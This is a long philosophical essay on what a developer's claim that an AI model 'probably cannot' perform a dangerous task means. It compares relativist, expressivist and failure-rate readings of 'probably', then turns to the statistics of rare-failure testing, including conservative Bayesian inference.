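If the truth of a claim varies with the assessor, a speaker who wants to say only true things needs to know whose assessment matters. Egan and colleagues propose that speakers should say only what is true as assessed from the context they are in. They reject requiring a claim to be true relative to every context, because that would forbid too many ordinary remarks. Nor do they think truth relative to at least one context is enough, since a human could then say that rotting flesh tastes great on the grounds that vultures like it.

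MacFarlane's second norm requires a speaker to retract an earlier assertion once it has turned out to be false relative to her current context.

In March the developer's evidence made the inability 70% likely, so the claim satisfied the norm for assertion. When the developer reads the institute's results in June, the claim is false as the developer now assesses it, so the second norm requires the developer to withdraw it. The developer can do so without admitting that it broke the first norm in March.

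The second norm distinguishes relativism from its nearest rival. On the rival view, "probably p" is also true only relative to a body of evidence, but the speaker's context selects that evidence for all assessors. Someone who held this view would agree with the relativist about what the developer could say in March but disagree about what it has to do in June. *Retractions*, a paper about MacFarlane's proposal, also stresses that the normative difference depends on retraction being obligatory.

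MacFarlane's version of the duty to retract leaves a gap that matters for safety claims. On his account, if George keeps quiet or Sally doesn't believe him, she has no objective reason to retract, because she hasn't come to know anything new. Likewise, a developer that never opens the institute's report, or sincerely disbelieves it, would have no duty to withdraw its claim. A relativist can say that the developer has a separate duty to look into credible outside results. That seems right, but this duty would come from the danger involved, not from the meaning of "probably".

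Rules that contain these words raise a different problem. Suppose that company policy is to release a model only if it probably cannot do the dangerous task. If the June assessor's evidence decides whether the March claim was true, the March release may seem to have broken the policy. Egan and colleagues consider a mother who tells her son Keith to carry an umbrella on a given day if and only if it might rain that day. Monday's forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, so he takes one, and the day stays dry. He did as she said, even though he knows on Tuesday that it didn't rain. They explain that people comply with a command if they act in a way that makes it true in the context of the action. By this account, the March release complied with the policy, although the developer must later withdraw the statement that justified it.

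### Why say something you expect to withdraw?

When Hacking's mate suggests checking the log before anyone dives, he expects to have to retract one of his two "might" claims about the wreck. Nobody objects, so it can't generally be wrong to make a "might" claim that one expects to retract. MacFarlane adds in a footnote that a speaker may reasonably hold back a claim she knows she will have to retract almost at once, even if it is true given her current evidence. He doesn't specify how soon the retraction must come for this to apply.

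A developer can say that a model "probably" cannot do a task and still expect its next test to make it withdraw the claim. This can't happen with a decisive test, because a developer that thinks it 70% likely that the model cannot do the task must think it only 30% likely that the test will show otherwise. But many tests aren't decisive. Suppose the developer's figure is 60%, and it is about to inspect the model's internal workings. If the model lacks the ability, the inspection has a 50% chance of proving it. If the model has the ability, the inspection will prove nothing. The inspection therefore has a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of producing a proof and a 70% chance of finding nothing. Finding nothing would lower the probability that the model lacks the ability from 60% to about 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7), and the developer would have to withdraw its claim.

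So the developer could truly say both "the model probably cannot do this" and "we will probably have to withdraw that after the inspection". The norm for assertion permits the first statement without requiring the developer to add the second, which most readers would very much want to hear.

### Assessors who know less

In the cases so far, the later assessor knows more than the speaker, but a later assessor can also know less, because companies lose records and staff. Suppose the developer has lost the March data by December, and a new head of safety, who knows nothing about the model and has never heard of the institute, reads the March sentence. On her evidence, the model is as likely to have the ability as not. Under the simplest relativist rule, she can correctly call the March claim false, but she ought to say that she can't tell.

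MacFarlane takes this objection from the philosopher Richard Dietz (2008). In MacFarlane's version, he proves a theorem one day and says that it must be true. The next day he can't remember whether he proved it, refuted it or did neither. For all he now knows, the theorem is false, so by the simplest rule he could say that his earlier claim was false. He agrees that this would be bizarre.

*CIA Leaks* (von Fintel and Gillies 2008) shows that the same problem arises when people simply pass on information. A spymaster knows that exactly one of his agents P, Q and R is a traitor. One informant has seen that it is P or Q and sends a note saying that it must be one of those two. Another sends a note saying that it must be Q or R. The spymaster concludes that it is Q. But when the notes arrive, his own knowledge leaves all three open, so by the simplest rule both notes are false as he assesses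 them, and it would be strange for him to draw a conclusion from two notes he considers false. A safety board that reads reports from two testing teams is in much the same position.

A relativist could say that the spymaster reasons about his informants and infers that Jack wouldn't have written the note unless he knew that R was innocent. Von Fintel and Gillies allow this, but ask why listeners reason this way about Jack when they simply contradict Sally.

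Another remedy is to pool what the speaker knew with what the assessor knows. This gives the right results for the theorem and the spies. Von Fintel and Gillies object that it can't account for some of the disagreements that relativists set out to explain. If one person knows that p is false and says "it can't be that p", pooling makes that claim true for every assessor, so someone who says "it might be that p" would be wrong to deny it. MacFarlane objects that nobody could repeat another person's claim, because if I say again what Sally said, my knowledge replaces hers in the pool.

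He prefers what he calls Flexible Relativism, on which the context of assessment also determines whose information counts. Someone deciding whether a speaker is trustworthy should generally pool the speaker's information with her own, while someone guiding her own inquiry may use only her own. This view has sensible implications for the new head of safety. If she wants to know how good the company's testing was in March, the lost data count, and she should admit that she can't judge the claim without them. If she is deciding whether to keep the model on sale, she should go by what she knows now and order a new test.

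The flexible version also predicts less. Von Fintel and Gillies suspect that once relativists appeal to which information is relevant, their view becomes a clumsy form of contextualism. MacFarlane can fairly reply that on his view the assessor's purposes determine what is relevant, which no contextualist would accept. But unless somebody can say in advance which information is relevant for which purposes, a relativist could fit the view to almost any verdict.

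### Old claims that nobody takes back

Von Fintel and Gillies think that rejecting a "might" claim gets sillier as the years go by. On the simplest rule it should get easier, because knowledge tends to accumulate. In their example, Al Capone testifies in the 1920s that the loot might be in a certain safe, and someone later opens the safe and finds it empty. A detective reading the transcript long afterward would hardly say that Capone was wrong. A flexible relativist can reply that the detective has no reason to apply his own knowledge to Capone's claim, but that reply has the weakness just described.

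Their next objection concerns lists of possibilities. If Sally says that Joe might be in Boston or he might be in New York, it follows that he might be in Boston and that he might be in New York. George knows that Joe is in New York, so on this view the first claim is false as he assesses it, and Sally's whole statement should be false too. Yet it would be absurd for George to say "That's false. He's in New York." Similarly, police who tell the press early on that many people might be the culprit don't have to take that back once they have narrowed the field to two. The same seems true of a developer whose risk report lists a dozen ways a model might cause harm and who later rules out eleven of them.

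Past-tense claims also cause trouble for the relativist rule. The open possibilities come from the assessor, so putting "might" in the past tense doesn't change them. In Dowell's example, which is much like one from von Fintel and Gillies, Emma finds no ice cream and says that there might have been some. Her claim sounds true, but the rule makes it false because she now knows that there was none.

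MacFarlane answers that in such cases people who explain their own actions can speak from their earlier point of view. An investor whose company has gone bankrupt can say that he bought shares because the company was going to be the next Google, and nobody concludes that it was. When there is no action to explain, MacFarlane thinks that careful speakers say "seemed". After investigators in Seoul found that a laboratory had not cloned any human stem cells, the *New York Times* wrote that until then it "had seemed possible" that the group had created two cloned lines. "Had been possible" would have sounded odd. If someone insists that it really was possible, one can ask when it stopped being possible, and the only answer is "when we found out", as if finding out had made it impossible. MacFarlane still regards how these words interact with tense as an unsolved problem, for his rivals as well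 as for him.

### Evidence that the speaker is going to lose

The future tense gives a sharper test. *Subjective Modality* (Boylan 2018) describes Alice, who leaves her keys in the kitchen on Monday night. She always forgets overnight where she put them, and can foresee that she will search her bedroom on Tuesday. On Monday she can't explain this by saying "Tomorrow I'll look in my bedroom because the keys might be on the nightstand." On Tuesday, having forgotten, she can say "The keys might be on the nightstand", and this seems acceptable.

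If "might" tracks what the speaker knows at the relevant time, Monday's sentence should sound fine, because what Alice knows on Tuesday won't rule out that the keys are on the nightstand. Boylan grants that relativists do better here. We know that the keys are in the kitchen and expect to go on knowing it, so on their view Monday's sentence is false when we assess it. But for the same reason, Tuesday's sentence is also false when we assess it, so it should sound just as bad.

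Relativists can reply by appealing to their norm for assertion. Under that norm, Alice may say Tuesday's sentence because it is true as she assesses it on Tuesday, and we can call it false without criticising her for saying it. This explains her behaviour, but not why the sentence sounds true to Boylan, who knows where the keys are.

Egan and colleagues had given another example. Two people discover that an earthquake will destroy humanity next week, and they decide to take a drug that will make them forget. Nobody else knows about the earthquake. Neither of the two can say "Tomorrow, humanity might survive", even though by tomorrow nobody will know about the earthquake.

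Boylan himself proposes that "might" depends on everything the relevant people have learned during an interval that starts after their last relevant loss of information. On Monday the interval includes Alice's discovery that the keys are in the kitchen, and this carries over to what she can say about Tuesday. By Tuesday a new interval has begun. This is a kind of contextualism, because the speaker's situation determines the interval, but it has an advantage in cases of deliberate forgetting. Suppose a developer's logs prove that a model can do the dangerous task, and the company plans to delete the logs in December. Staff who know this can't truly say now that in January it will be possible that the model lacks the ability. But a new employee in January who has never seen the logs could say in good faith that the model might lack it.

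### From "might" to "probably"

Some of these arguments change when the word is "probably". The objection from lists disappears, because Joe can't be more than 50% likely to be in Boston and more than 50% likely to be in New York, so "he's probably in Boston or he's probably in New York" doesn't imply both halves. The objection from old claims is weaker, because further evidence can make a "probably" claim true again. If inconclusive results in June lowered the probability of the model's inability to 40%, and better tests in September raised it to 80%, the March claim would be false in June and true in September, and the developer could reinstate the claim it had withdrawn. Boylan's account also needs substantial revision, because it relies on the fact that new information only ever removes possibilities.

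To apply this rule to "might", we only need to know what the assessor's knowledge rules out. The rule needs more detail for "probably", because people who know the same things can differ in confidence. The chief tester and her colleague had the same data, but she was 90% confident and her colleague was 70%. If "probably" requires 80%, a relativist has to decide whether the two are in different contexts of assessment.

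The relativist rule seems to give the wrong result for the winning lottery ticket. Anyone who has seen the draw knows that the ticket won, so by this rule they should judge its owner's earlier claim that it would probably lose to be false. Hacking raised a similar problem about "possible", since after a man has lost a fair lottery, it is still correct to say that it was perfectly possible that he would win. MacFarlane replies that this "possible" is about what could have happened rather than what anyone knows, and he is less willing to accept the sentence if he supposes that the universe is deterministic. A relativist can likewise say that "probably lose" was about the chances in the draw. The March claim is harder to read that way, because when the developer wrote it, the model either had the ability or didn't.

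The evidence from retraction changes most. Sally never asserted or believed that Joe was in Boston, so MacFarlane could argue that she is taking back the claim that he *might* be there. But a developer that writes "the model probably cannot do this" does lean towards believing that it cannot. If the developer says in June that it was wrong, it may be giving up only that belief, not the claim about probability. Von Fintel and Gillies point out that when someone says "I think it's raining", the natural denial is "No, it isn't", which denies that it is raining, not that the speaker thinks so. They add that a denial can also target the speaker's grounds. A villain who falls for planted evidence and says that James Bond might be in Zürich is open to criticism for trusting that evidence, even if his claim was true.

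The institute could therefore say "that was wrong" about the March report and mean that the model has the ability, or that the testing was poor. In neither case does the truth value of a probability claim have to change. People's judgements would support relativism about "probably" only if they called the probability claim itself false while setting aside both the ability and the quality of the tests. Even for "might", people's judgements may not support relativism. Marques, in *Falsity and Retraction*, reports experiments that she takes to count against it.

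## The view that "probably" expresses confidence and describes no evidence

When the institute answers "the model probably cannot do this" with "yes, it can", it is talking about the model, not anybody's evidence. Expressivists take this disagreement at face value. They think "probably" doesn't describe a body of evidence, so nobody has to decide whether the relevant evidence is the speaker's, the group's or the assessor's.

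### Guarded assertion

Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), held that someone who adds "probably" to a statement asserts the same thing more cautiously. Botting (2018), who accepts only part of this account, illustrates it with "It will rain this evening" and "It will probably rain this evening." On this account, the two sentences have the same content but differ in force, which is the kind of act a speaker performs and how firmly she commits herself. The first is a plain assertion and the second is a guarded one. Similarly, "I will probably come to the party" is a guarded promise.

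Toulmin supported this view with the way people disagree about forecasts. Someone who thinks a forecast of rain is wrong says "It won't rain", whether the forecaster said "It will rain" or "It will probably rain". If the second forecast were about a probability, the natural reply would be that the probability of rain is low. On this account, the developer guardedly asserted in March that the model could not do the task, and the June test showed that it could.

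Toulmin was arguing against Carnap, who had separated two concepts of probability: the degree to which some evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how frequently something happens in a long series. According to *Beyond Toulmin vs. Carnap on ‘Probability’*, Carnap thought that both were legitimate meanings of the word. Toulmin replied that confirmation and frequency are both kinds of evidence that a speaker should consider before saying "probably", and that the evidence for a judgement is not part of its meaning. On this view, a forecaster may predict rain because the barometer is falling, but her forecast is about the weather. Likewise, the 60 failed attempts gave the developer grounds for its claim but are not part of what the claim means.

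Carnap's side of the argument looks stronger when the probability is given as a number. If the chief tester says that the probability of success on the next attempt is 1/62, she seems to be stating the result of a calculation that a colleague could check, rather than expressing a degree of caution.

How guarded a claim is can also differ from how good its grounds are. Botting points out that people with conclusive grounds may still hedge if a mistake would have serious consequences. In the epigraph to Toulmin's chapter *Probability* (2003 edition), Eleanor Farjeon recalls that her eldest brother, as a boy, was so afraid of making a false statement that he added "perhaps" to everything he said, even when his mother asked whether it was him. A nervous company could use "probably" in the same way, and the word would then reflect its fear of being wrong rather than its test results.

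Toulmin's distinction between improper and mistaken claims is close to the distinction between unwarranted and false claims. On his account, the June test showed that the March claim was mistaken, whether or not it was also improper.

Price reached a similar view by elimination. He asked what state of mind lies behind "it is probable that q", and how that state affects what people do. Suppose that an action would help someone if q is true exactly as much as it would harm her if q is false. If she is ready to say that q is probable, she will normally take the action. On most theories, she believes a special kind of fact, perhaps about how confident it would be rational to be, or about an objective chance. Such theories need an explanation of why this belief should make her act as if q were true, and Price found that most relied on a notion of rationality. He examined the theories in two groups,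 rejected both, and concluded that "probably" expresses a partial belief in the way that a plain assertion expresses a full one. On this view, the action needs no further explanation, because being more confident of q than not is already a reason to take an even bet on it.

### "If the model is probably safe, release it"

Someone can issue this rule while believing that the model is dangerous, so she isn't asserting, even guardedly, that it is safe. Peter Geach and John Searle raised this objection to theories like Toulmin's. Philosophers call it the embedding problem because it concerns words embedded in larger sentences. The same problem arises for similar accounts of other expressions, and Price (1983), in *The Use of Force in a Theory of Meaning*, mentions "it is true that", "it is known that" and calling something good.

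If "probably" marks a guarded assertion, it must mean something else inside an "if" clause, where the speaker makes no such assertion. Suppose testers report that a model is probably safe, and the board releases it because the policy is to release it if it is probably safe. This simple inference is sound only if "probably safe" means the same in the report as in the policy, and on this view it does not.

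A defender of the force theory could paraphrase the rule as "if you are willing to assert guardedly that the model is safe, release it". That rule is much worse, because a reckless team would be willing to assert this without running any tests.

Negation causes similar trouble. A reviewer who says "it is not the case that the model is probably safe" may think that the odds are even, so she is asserting neither that the model is safe nor that it is unsafe. Perhaps she is refusing to make the guarded assertion. But the company could also adopt the rule "if it is not the case that the model is probably safe, keep testing", and nobody refuses anything by writing that. Her remark also weakens Toulmin's argument from disagreement. Someone can disagree with the forecast by saying "it won't rain", but also by saying "no, it's fifty-fifty", which disputes only the forecaster's confidence.

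Searle's version of the objection uses the past tense. "It was probable in March that the model lacked the ability" could be right even if nobody had asserted anything in March. Botting agrees with Searle that Toulmin confused what people do with a word and what the word means. Botting thinks people use "probably" to make guarded assertions, but that the word means an objective probability, which he interprets as a relation to *all* the evidence. This interpretation is close to Price's widest readings of "the existing evidence" and has the same difficulty, since speakers know they don't have all the evidence.

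The position of "probably" in a sentence also matters. Price limited his account to sentences that begin, in effect, with "it is probable that", and set aside "all galaxies probably contain intelligent life" when it means that each galaxy probably does. Suppose that a company has 12 models, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one is unsafe is about 72% (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72), so it is right to say "probably, at least one of our models is unsafe", but wrong to say "at least one of our models is probably unsafe", because each model is 90% likely to be safe. The force theory can treat the first sentence as a guarded assertion that at least one model is unsafe. It cannot treat the second in a similar way, because the speaker has no particular model in mind to make a guarded assertion about.

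Price replied to Geach and Searle in the longest chapter of his thesis. In a note accompanying *The Use of Force in a Theory of Meaning*, he says he later favoured an answer that relied more on semantic minimalism, roughly the view that a sentence needs very little to count as true or false. On this view, a sentence can express an attitude and still make sense after "if" or "it is true that". This reply may show that embedding "probably" is legitimate, but a theory should also predict what the larger sentence means, as more recent theories try to do.

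### A condition on states of information

Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, offers a new argument that "probably" doesn't describe evidence. His examples are about rain, but the argument works just as well for the March case. Compare two instructions:

- Suppose that the model can do the task, and that our evidence makes it likely that it cannot.
- Suppose that the model can do the task, and that it probably cannot.

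The first is easy to follow, and in fact describes the situation that the developer may have been in. The second sounds contradictory. If "it probably cannot" meant "our evidence makes it likely that it cannot", the second should be just as easy to follow as the first. (A contextualist can reply that supposing something adds it to the relevant evidence, but then has to explain why this happens with "probably" and not with "our evidence makes it likely".)

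On Yalcin's account, a sentence is true or false only relative to both a possible world and a state of information, which he models as an assignment of probabilities. "Probably p" is true relative to any state of information that gives p a probability above ½. After "suppose", the relevant state is whatever the person is supposing. No state satisfies the second instruction, because its first half requires a state in which the model certainly can do the task, and its second half requires one in which it more likely than not can't.

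Because "probably" imposes the same condition wherever it appears, Yalcin can explain the sentences that the force theory could not. "It is not the case that the model is probably safe" is true relative to states that give safety a probability of ½ or less. "The model is probably not safe" requires a probability below ½, so a reviewer who thinks the odds are even can accept the first sentence and reject the second. The board's inference also works, because "probably safe" imposes the same condition in the testers' report and in the release policy.

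Sentences with "if" are still difficult for this view. Yalcin suggests that we evaluate them by changing our state of information as little as possible to meet the "if" condition, then checking whether the rest of the sentence holds. There is a standard way to do this when the condition is a plain fact, such as the model having failed a test. Yalcin admits that it is less obvious what to do when the condition itself contains a word like "probably". Someone might come to think that a model is probably safe because it failed more attempts at the dangerous task, or because its safeguards had improved, and these two reasons would leave them with different opinions about other matters.

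Schulz (2010) objects that Yalcin's account of valid inference can't handle reasoning from uncertain premises. For Yalcin, an inference is valid if every state of information that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. "The model cannot do this" therefore implies "the model must be unable to do this". But a developer that is 70% confident of the first shouldn't be 70% confident of the second, since it knows its information doesn't rule out the ability.

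Yalcin's theory also needs an account of what a speaker does when she says "probably". In one account he considers, Cleopatra expresses her confidence when she says that Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's, but she doesn't *say* that she is confident. She is talking about ships, just as the developer in March was talking about the model. If the developer had been reporting its own confidence, its claim would have been true as long as its staff were confident, and the June test would have been irrelevant.

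On this view, the March claim invites readers to treat the model's inability as more likely than not. In his discussion of "might", Yalcin says that such a claim expresses no proposition, so we can ask whether to accept it but not whether it is true. A reader in April who knew nothing else about the model had some reason to accept the March claim, but a reader in June who has seen the institute's results should not.

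The standard for accepting a claim depends on the purpose of the conversation. Yalcin's example is "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease", which sounds like a research finding. He explains that people in such conversations try to keep what they take for granted in line with what experts know, though he allows that they may instead aim to match what an ideal investigation would show. A model report is plausibly a conversation of this kind. If its readers want their opinions to match what a competent investigation would find, the March claim was already the wrong one to accept in March. Hacking's point about practicable investigations can therefore be kept as a view about what a report's readers are trying to achieve. The expressivist doesn't have to derive the standard from the meaning of "probably", but somebody still has to decide which standard applies.

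Yalcin adds that a state of information assigns probabilities only to the possibilities it distinguishes. If the developer had never thought about specialist tools, it would have had no opinion about what the model could do with them. Its mistake would then have been to say "probably" about a question it had not considered.

Eric Swanson developed a related view, beginning with his thesis *Interactions with Context* (2006). He holds that "probably" places a constraint on credences, and that a speaker who uses it advises her audience to meet that constraint. The audience can follow the advice in "It's probably in the car or it's probably in the garage" either by being confident that it's in the car or by being confident that it's in the garage. On this view, the March claim advised readers to be more confident than not that the model lacked the ability. This became bad advice in June, but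 that doesn't mean the March claim was ever false.

### Contents that people can believe

Yalcin notices a problem for the idea that "probably" always expresses a degree of confidence. People don't suppose things more or less strongly, yet someone can suppose that the model is probably safe, so "probably" seems to be part of what she supposes.

Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, treats the content of a sentence as a set of probability measures, each of which assigns probabilities to propositions. The content of "the model probably cannot do this" is the set of measures that make the inability more likely than not, and someone believes it if her credences belong to that set. She can believe it without having any belief about evidence. In her later book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Moss argued that people can know such contents as well as believe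 them. This provides a way to criticise the developer, which had skipped an obvious check and so may have believed in March, but not known, that the model probably lacked the ability.

Moss's theory also aims to explain hedges applied to other hedges. On Yalcin's original semantics, "it is probable that the model is probably safe" means the same as "the model is probably safe". Whether "probably safe" holds depends only on the state of information, so within any one state it holds in every possible world or in none. Its probability is therefore 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not.

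Moss argues that people do hear a difference. In her example, Liem likes green shirts. Eric has seen him on 800 days, and he wore green on 500 of them. Madeleine has seen him on eight days, and he wore green on five. Both think there is a 62.5% chance that he is wearing green today, so both can say that he probably is. But Eric can say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, whereas Madeleine should say only that it might be probable. If each then saw him on eight more days and he never wore green, Eric's proportion would fall from 62.5% to 62%, while Madeleine's would fall to 31%. Moss takes the outer word, "definitely" or "might", to reflect the weight of the speaker's evidence, meaning how much evidence there is and so how far new data would shift the speaker's opinion.

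The March sentence has no outer hedge. A developer that was 70% confident after a year of testing with every available tool could write the same sentence as one that was 70% confident after 60 attempts without specialist tools. The second developer would have described its position better by writing "it may be that the model probably cannot do this, but we haven't tested it with specialist tools".

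MacFarlane is sympathetic to Moss's approach but sees a difficulty with sentences that are partly about probability and partly about the world, such as "either the testers used the wrong settings, or the model probably cannot do this". Whether the settings were wrong is a fact about the test, regardless of how confident anyone is. MacFarlane therefore prefers to treat the content of a sentence as made up of pairs, each combining a possible world with a state of information.

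### What was the developer wrong about?

If the developer stated no fact in March, it could still take its claim back in June, just as people withdraw advice, orders and invitations, none of which is true or false. It is harder to explain why the developer might say it had been *wrong*.

It could mean only that it had been wrong about the model. But Sally can't mean anything like that when she takes back her claim, since she never thought Joe was in Boston. And the man with the winning lottery ticket was wrong about his ticket without being wrong to say "probably".

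Another answer is that calling a "probably" claim false expresses one's own confidence. Moss imagines seeing Liem in a red shirt and overhearing Eric say that it is almost certainly the case that Liem is probably wearing green. Moss thinks it would be pedantic but acceptable to reply that this is "just false", since it isn't the case that Liem is probably wearing green. Moss takes this as evidence against contextualism, just as MacFarlane takes Sally's case. An expressivist can take the reply as a refusal to share Eric's confidence. Similarly, when the developer says in June that it was wrong, it is rejecting the confidence it had in March in light of what it now knows.

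This view gives much the same verdicts as relativism and uses similar formal machinery. Yalcin acknowledges that he followed MacFarlane in evaluating sentences relative to a body of information, but they disagree about what speakers do with the sentences. MacFarlane needs a separate norm to explain why speakers must retract. An expressivist can say instead that if the developer leaves its report on its website in June, it still recommends a confidence it no longer has. It would be silly to insist on correcting Al Capone's testimony about the safe, perhaps because nobody still relies on it.

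An expressivist can therefore explain why the developer should withdraw its claim, and can criticise the developer for skipping the two-week test. But if a regulator accuses the developer of publishing a false statement in March, an expressivist will say that the regulator must look for one elsewhere in the report, for example in its description of the tests.

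## The view that the claim reports a failure rate belonging to the model

The regulator could reply that the developer did state a fact about the model's failure rate in March. A test measures that rate without changing it. If "the model probably cannot do this" means that the failure rate is very low, the claim was already true or false in March, whatever tests anyone had run or could have run.

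### A rate that nobody has to measure

This view fits language models better than it fits coins. A philosopher who calls a coin's bias a physical property has to argue that the property exists. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and drawing one at random, so the model and its settings together fix how probable every answer to a given prompt is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) computed the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer to questions about making dangerous substances. This takes a single pass through the model, and the model never has to give the answer. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It was small but above zero for many queries, including some that the model mostly refused.

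Researchers who estimate such probabilities assume that a true value exists. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes recent work that treats harmful outputs as rare events arising from a model's distribution of responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score the estimates, which can be too high or too low only if there is a true value. The scoring matters because an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure, and one that is too high can raise a false alarm.

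The view also easily accounts for sentences that are difficult for rival views. "If the failure rate is below 1%, release the model" uses "failure rate" in the same sense as a test report, so Geach and Searle's objection doesn't arise. The developer and the institute disagree about one quantity, even though they have different evidence. If the developer says in June that it was wrong, the developer means that the rate was higher than it had claimed.

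### What 60 clean attempts show

An attempt is clean if the model does not do the harmful thing. If the 60 attempts in March were independent and each had the same failure rate *r*, the chance that all 60 would be clean is (1 − *r*)^60. This chance falls to 5% when *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Statisticians call this value of *r* an exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of clean attempts and gives 5%.

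The 95% classical confidence that the rate is below 4.9% describes the test. If the rate had been above 4.9%, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that classical confidence and credence have "radically different meanings". To get a 95% credence that the rate is below 4.9%, the developer also needs a prior, meaning an opinion about the rate before the test.

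With the uniform prior that Laplace's rule assumes, the expected rate after 60 clean attempts is 1/62, or about 1.6%. The credence that the rate is under 5% is 1 − 0.95^61, or about 96%, which is close to the classical figure only because the prior is uniform. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100% and halves the expected rate to about 0.8%. Switching priors changes what the developer should believe without changing the model.

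The expected rate is also easy to mistake for the rate itself. Suppose one developer knows that its model's failure rate is exactly 1.6%. Another is 98% sure that its model's rate is zero, but thinks there is a 2% chance that it is 80%. Both should assign a probability of 1.6% to the next attempt making the model fail. But over 100 attempts, the first developer should assign a probability of about 80% (1 − 0.984^100) to at least one failure, and the second only about 2%.

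Ruling out low failure rates takes far more testing. A developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to bound the rate at 0.1%, and about 300,000 to bound it at 1 in 100,000. Low rates matter when people can keep trying. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Recent methods need fewer tests because they record more than whether each attempt passed or failed. Jones and colleagues measured each query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the query produces the behavior being tested for, and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended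 it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. In their tests of the single worst query, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it gives a developer false reassurance.

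*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model, which often gives harmful answers, then reweights them to match the model under test. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the model under test, but periodically shifts effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be leading to the harmful result.

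A developer could use these methods to learn a good deal about rare successes under the March conditions, but not about what happens when somebody adds specialist tools. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers faced the same problem earlier with software that shuts down nuclear reactors or drives cars, where failures may be too rare to appear in any practical test. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. When tests produce few or no failures, there is too little data to correct a badly chosen prior, so the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior she can justify, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering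 goal. Infinitely many priors fit that description. She uses the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make, and reports the resulting confidence in that claim.

Let θ be her confidence before the test that the rate is at or below a goal ε, and suppose she wants to claim that the rate is at or below some higher bound *b*. After *n* clean attempts, the worst prior has put θ exactly at ε and everything else just above *b*. Her confidence in the claim is then at least

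θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^n].

Suppose a developer aimed for a failure rate of 0.1% and wants 95% confidence that its model's rate is at most 1%. If the developer was already 90% confident of having met its goal, it needs 83 attempts without a failure. If it was only 10% confident, it needs 569. The classical calculation requires 299. Zhao and colleagues' figures for driverless cars follow the same pattern. Suppose the goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the developer wants to show that it causes deaths no more often than they do. This takes 69 million miles without a death if the developer was 90% confident of having met the goal, and 476 million if it was 10% confident. The classical figure is 275 million.

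The prior confidence is what reduces the testing needed, so the developer has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that carmakers could verify a relatively simple safety system that takes over when the main software fails. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that a new language model lacks a dangerous ability. Weaker models may have lacked it, but developers build new models to be more capable. The method also cannot support any bound below the goal, however long the record without failures, because the worst prior may have put all of θ exactly at the goal.

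One version of the method comes close to supporting the word "cannot" in the March claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss Strigini and Povyakalo's treatment of software that may have no faults at all, and so a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose that before the 60 attempts the developer was 50% confident that the rate under those conditions was zero, and had no view about how to spread the other 50%. After 60 clean attempts, its credence that the 61st would succeed should be at most about 0.5%, however the other 50% was spread. A single success would remove this bound, because it would prove that the rate isn't zero, and the developer's stated beliefs would allow the other 50% to be concentrated near a rate of 100%.

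The prior that is most conservative for one claim may be generous to another. The choice of prior can also greatly change how many trials are needed. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean trials to be about 99% confident that the next 46 will be clean. In one example, Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 clean trials.

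### When 60 attempts count for less

All the calculations for the March test treat the 60 attempts as independent. Suppose the testers in fact tried six prompts ten times each, and the ten tries with any one prompt always had the same result. They would then have only six independent results, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 4.9% to about 39%. Ted Sanders of OpenAI makes a similar point in a comment quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). He says the "sample size" is ambiguous when a test has three topics, 150 questions and ten samples per question, all from one trained model.

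A long run of clean tests can also become a reason to doubt the testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. Her worst-case confidence that the software meets its target at first rises as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. The tests may have been too easy, or the scoring may have missed the failures, and these explanations become more plausible as the record lengthens. In the extreme case, where every result repeats the one before, a system with a 5% failure rate would produce a clean record of any length 95% of the time. An assessor doesn't have to adopt this worst case as her own opinion, but it shows that more tests of the same kind may not help, though reading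 the transcripts and checking the scoring might.

Even many independent attempts would measure the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define the failure rate of a car's safety monitor for one narrow set of conditions, and a different speed band counts as a different set. Their example is city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

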